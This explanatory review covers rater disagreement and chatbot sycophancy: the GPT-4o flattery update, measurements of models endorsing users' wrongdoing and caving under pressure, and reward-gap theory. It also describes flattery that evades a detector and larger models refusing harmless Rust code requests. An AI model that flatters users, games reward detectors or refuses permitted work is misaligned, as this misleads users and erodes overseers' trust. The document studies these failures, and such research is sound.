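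The causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* give this objection some support. About a fifth of the disputes involved a request with more than one reasonable reading, and these would disappear if the user stated the intended one. Stating a length, format or level of expertise could remove many more. *PairPref* (2026) measured this directly by having two annotators decide whether a user's known preference applied in each of 400 short situations. They agreed in 99.25% of cases. However, the researchers had revised 112 of the situations beforehand, and deciding whether a preference applies is easier than choosing between two good answers.

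Background about the user seems to resolve disagreement less well than context that clarifies the request. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred answers written with access to their personal memories 39% of the time and answers written without them 42% of the time. When the model was instructed to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Participants in PRISM-X also chose a model with a personal profile in its prompt less often than the same kind of model without one, though much of that difference came from its shorter answers.

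Some evidence also suggests that clearer instructions help raters agree. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed about 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference and 67 to 69% of the time when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the similarity study, annotators agreed more about form (alpha of 0.61) than about overall similarity (0.37), but slightly less about meaning (0.33). Narrower questions can produce more consistent labels if they are also clear, but the developer then has to resolve part of the disagreement by deciding how to weigh the answers.

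The argument that more capable models will remove these conflicts is weaker. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better, which suggests that some of the tension came from small models confusing harmful requests with harmless ones. But in the 2025 stress test, larger models refused a harmless request for code that uses the "unsafe" feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller versions treated it as routine. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, so it is unclear how much capability affects these conflicts today.

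Some differences remain even when the request is clear and identical. In PRISM, groups of people who typed nearly the same question still preferred different answers. One such group, with seven religious and seven non-religious participants, asked whether God exists.

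## Sycophancy in released chatbots, traced back to the feedback

Sycophancy includes flattery as well as agreement with false beliefs. Researchers can trace it from a released product back to the human feedback better than they can trace most other failures. One developer has published what it changed before its chatbot became sycophantic. Later studies have measured the behaviour, how users react to it and the rewards that encourage it.

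### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

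OpenAI fine-tunes its models on example answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

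This can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting answer 1 point above an agreeing one, while the thumbs ratings score the agreeing answer 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs ratings get 20% of the weight, the correcting answer leads by 0.5 points. The two answers tie at 40%, and at 50% the agreeing answer leads by 0.25 points.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests before release measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured approval.

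Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities. Offering several personalities makes sense if users want different things, but it won't help a user who picks a flattering one and believes its answers.

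The episode suggests that a change in feedback can alter a chatbot's behaviour within a single update. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI introduced and withdrew several changes together.

### How often chatbots side with their users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 11 models, including four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open models. The team measured the share of answers that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a side.

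| Type of request | Number | Endorsed by models, on average | Endorsed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | – |

The paper's summary says that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. The 49% must be a difference in percentage points, since 87% is more than twice 39%.

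The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes one case in which a user had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top answer on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the user had done nothing wrong, praised the intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

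The figure for people is 0% because the researchers kept only posts on which the Reddit community had ruled against the author. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would therefore look more lenient than people. The results held up when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead. The rates also leave out answers that took no side. A typical model took a side in only about 1,400 of its 6,560 answers to statements about harmful acts such as forgery and deception, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly 10% of all its answers to these statements.

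### What flattery does to people's ratings

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had ruled against them, and read an AI answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing answer compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

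| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that an AI had written the answer changed the effect on their judgement, although participants trusted answers less when they believed an AI had written them.

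The quality ratings matter most for RLHF because preference training relies on similar judgements. People gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to put things right, so training on those ratings would reward harmful answers. However, the experiments had no neutral condition, so the difference may come partly from people rating critical answers lower. The researchers had found that participants often read neutral answers as approval.

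### Models released in the second half of 2026

The models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A language model played a user who kept pushing for a particular answer over five messages, for example asking for support in accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. Another model judged whether the chatbot had given in or flattered the user, and it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

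In the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy, the chatbots' failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). GPT-6 Astra failed in 27%. About a third of the failures were severe. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position in response to pressure alone. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would miss most of them.

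The researchers wrote two versions of each conversation and, where they could, kept one in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This made the test harder, especially for DeepSeek's model, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use.

Two other sources suggest that the problem persists. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten slightly older models and found large differences in sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were among the most. Many models flattered users more in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after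 a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that got worse.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried changing the system prompt. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64% to 7% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%, but it made both models colder. In 110 separate conversations that tested whether a chatbot acknowledged what users had shared about their feelings and circumstances, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 42% and GPT-6 Astra's from 1% to 15.5%. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy failures to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6 Astra without making them colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the large effect of a few instructions suggests that these models can often identify the better answer but don't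 give it by default.

### How a reward gap becomes flattery

Shapira and colleagues explain how training can increase agreement. Take the presenter who believes that rehearsing makes speakers worse. Let each answer count as 1 if it agrees with this belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a small optimisation strength k,

change in agreement ≈ k × covariance of agreement and reward under the reference policy

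The formula comes from replacing exp(k × r) in the solution for the trained policy with 1 + k × r. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards. With only two kinds of answer, it simplifies to

covariance = p × (1 − p) × gap

where p is the share of agreeing answers before training and the gap is their average reward minus that of the correcting answers. If the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, the gap is 0.5 and k = 1, agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, or about 10 points. The exact formula gives a rise of 11 points if all answers of the same kind get the same reward. With k = 5, agreement rises to 84%.

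The factor p × (1 − p) is small when a model is confident, which makes its answer harder to shift. If the reference policy agrees only 2% of the time, the same gap adds about 1 point at k = 1. Shapira and colleagues' claim that confidence effectively eliminates the effect holds only under weak optimisation, because at k = 10 the same gap would raise agreement from 2% to 75%.

Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% are excellent and score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and under weak optimisation (k = 0.5) their share rises from 30% to 39%. Under strong optimisation (k = 2) it falls to about 1%, because the few excellent corrections dominate. A few badly overrated flattering answers could have the opposite effect. A developer therefore can't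 safely predict the result of a long training run from average rewards.

### How raters create the gap

The gap can come directly from the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the gap equals B(x), the average log-odds that they choose agreement over correction. A gap of 0.5 then means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference is enough to produce the 84% above.

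The ratings from Cheng and colleagues' live chats give a rough estimate of the gap. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of the endorsing model is higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.37. Starting from 30% agreement, this gap would raise agreement to 38% at k = 1 and 73% at k = 5. But each participant saw only one of the models, and people who compare two answers side by side may choose differently.

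Sharma and colleagues (2023), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found the same tendency in preference data. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities, and both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more bias when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture, but it would apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, where the presenter who distrusts rehearsal also judges the reply. Independent raters who don't share the user's belief would remove the bias that comes from shared mistakes, but not the bias that comes from wanting to be kind.

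### Testing the prediction

To find out how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions, such as a wrong answer the user thinks may be right, or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and stick to the facts in the other 64. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

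On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The team then used best-of-n sampling with a separate policy. As n grew, the policy agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

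However, answers written under an instruction to be supportive may also be more cheerful or confident, and reward models may score that style higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. At least one of their prompts also had no false belief to correct, since the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. They measured the gap in the reward models without checking the raters' labels, so the experiment is better evidence for the step from reward to behaviour than for the step from raters to reward.

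The reward models favoured correction on the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, so preference training does not necessarily increase sycophancy overall. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts and −0.5 on the rest, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. With k = 1, agreement rises by 10 percentage points on the 35% but falls by about 3 points on average across all prompts.

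### Sycophancy before preference training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against blaming preference training. They ran three tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, the Perez test measures how often it shares the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures excessive validation in personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

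| Test and model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
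| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was close to zero. The largest rise after fine-tuning was OLMo 3's gain of nearly 12 points on the Perez test. That gain came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training had ended, so human raters can't have caused it directly.

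This is strong evidence against the common claim that sycophancy mainly comes from RLHF, at least for small open models. It is weaker evidence that raters are unbiased, because SmolLM3 already sided with the user on 92% of the Perez questions before preference training, which left little room for an increase. By the covariance formula, a gap of 0.5 would add at most about 4 points at k = 1. Yang and colleagues also tested DPO and a related method on these models, not reinforcement learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

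The team then examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activates it. For all three models, the preferred answers in preference pairs activated it more than the rejected ones, which is what biased raters would produce. But the fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as the preference data did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets.

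Those datasets contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone. The volume of data is also an imperfect guide to its effect, because preference training pushes the model directly towards one answer and away from another. Still, cleaning up only the preference pairs may leave much of the problem in place.

Human bias could also enter through the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues note that larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of these examples. A small model can then learn to flatter by imitating them, without being trained on raters' choices itself. The data can't show how often this happened, because the larger models' training recipes are secret.

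### Penalising agreement during training

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward when the raters' bias can't be removed. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × agreement(x, y)

For each prompt, the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

λ = (1/k) × ln(average of exp(k × r) for agreeing answers / average of exp(k × r) for correcting answers)

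or zero if this is negative. If all agreeing answers score 0.5 above all correcting ones, λ is 0.5 and exactly cancels the gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF in KL divergence. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the raters. But it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before. A model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would still do so, which is a serious limit if Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy begins.

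Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would use a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling.

The method needs a detector to classify whether an answer agrees with the user. The detector could be another language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. The developer also has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would train the model to contradict users who are right.

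Overoptimisation can happen even with a good detector, because the detector is itself a flawed proxy. Suppose it misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps because they never say "you're right" but mention only the facts that support the user. With 30% agreement at the start, a gap of 0.5, λ = 0.5 and k = 5, total agreement rises to 48%, which is much better than 84%. But the agreeing answers that the detector misses grow from 3% of all answers to 27%. The model has learned a subtler kind of flattery, and a developer who measured success with the same detector would see no increase.

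Cleaner training data are not yet a reliable alternative. Pulipaka and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic, one using DPO-style training and the other fine-tuning on examples. They conclude that no training-stage fix has been established. The best method from the automated researchers described earlier closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

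### Bias, conflict or thin coverage

Systematic rater bias explains much of this evidence. People rate flattering answers more highly, preference data favour answers that match users' beliefs, and the reward models score agreement with the user higher on many factual questions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many misjudged the answers rather than knowingly choosing comfort over truth. Random label noise explains the pattern poorly, since it would not favour agreement over correction.

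Conflicting objectives are harder to rule out. Some users may know that an answer flatters them and still prefer it, so their thumbs-up correctly records what they wanted at that moment. In that case, more careful raters would not change the result, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give approval relative to truth. OpenAI's distinction between short-term feedback and long-term satisfaction fits this explanation. The balanced prompt in *FIGS* shows that a model can often be truthful and warm at once, so at least part of the apparent conflict is avoidable. But some users want to hear that they were right even when they were wrong, and a warm tone doesn't satisfy that wish.

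Limited coverage could produce sycophancy even if every label were correct. If 95% of the users in a dataset who state a belief are right, raters will correctly prefer agreement in nearly all of these cases, and a reward model that can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones may learn to reward agreement in general. Adding more correctly labelled prompts with false beliefs should then reduce the problem. Coverage may be especially limited for long conversations in which a user keeps insisting, which is where the newest models fail most. However, the public reward models favoured correction on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, so they had learned more than just to reward agreement.

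Observing released chatbots doesn't show which of these explanations applies. A model that tells the presenter not to rehearse behaves the same way, and would get high user ratings, whether its raters shared the belief, wanted to be kind or never saw a similar prompt. Comparing different companies' models doesn't help much, because they differ in data, training methods and system prompts all at once. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update omit the ratings and the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't check the company's explanation.

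The preference labels would be more informative. A developer could take pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, and ask the original raters to judge them again after reading a fact-check. If they switch to the correction, their first labels were biased or mistaken. If they still prefer the agreeing answer, knowing it is wrong, approval and truth really conflict. If they preferred the correction from the start but the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher, the labels are sound and the reward model has generalised badly from them.
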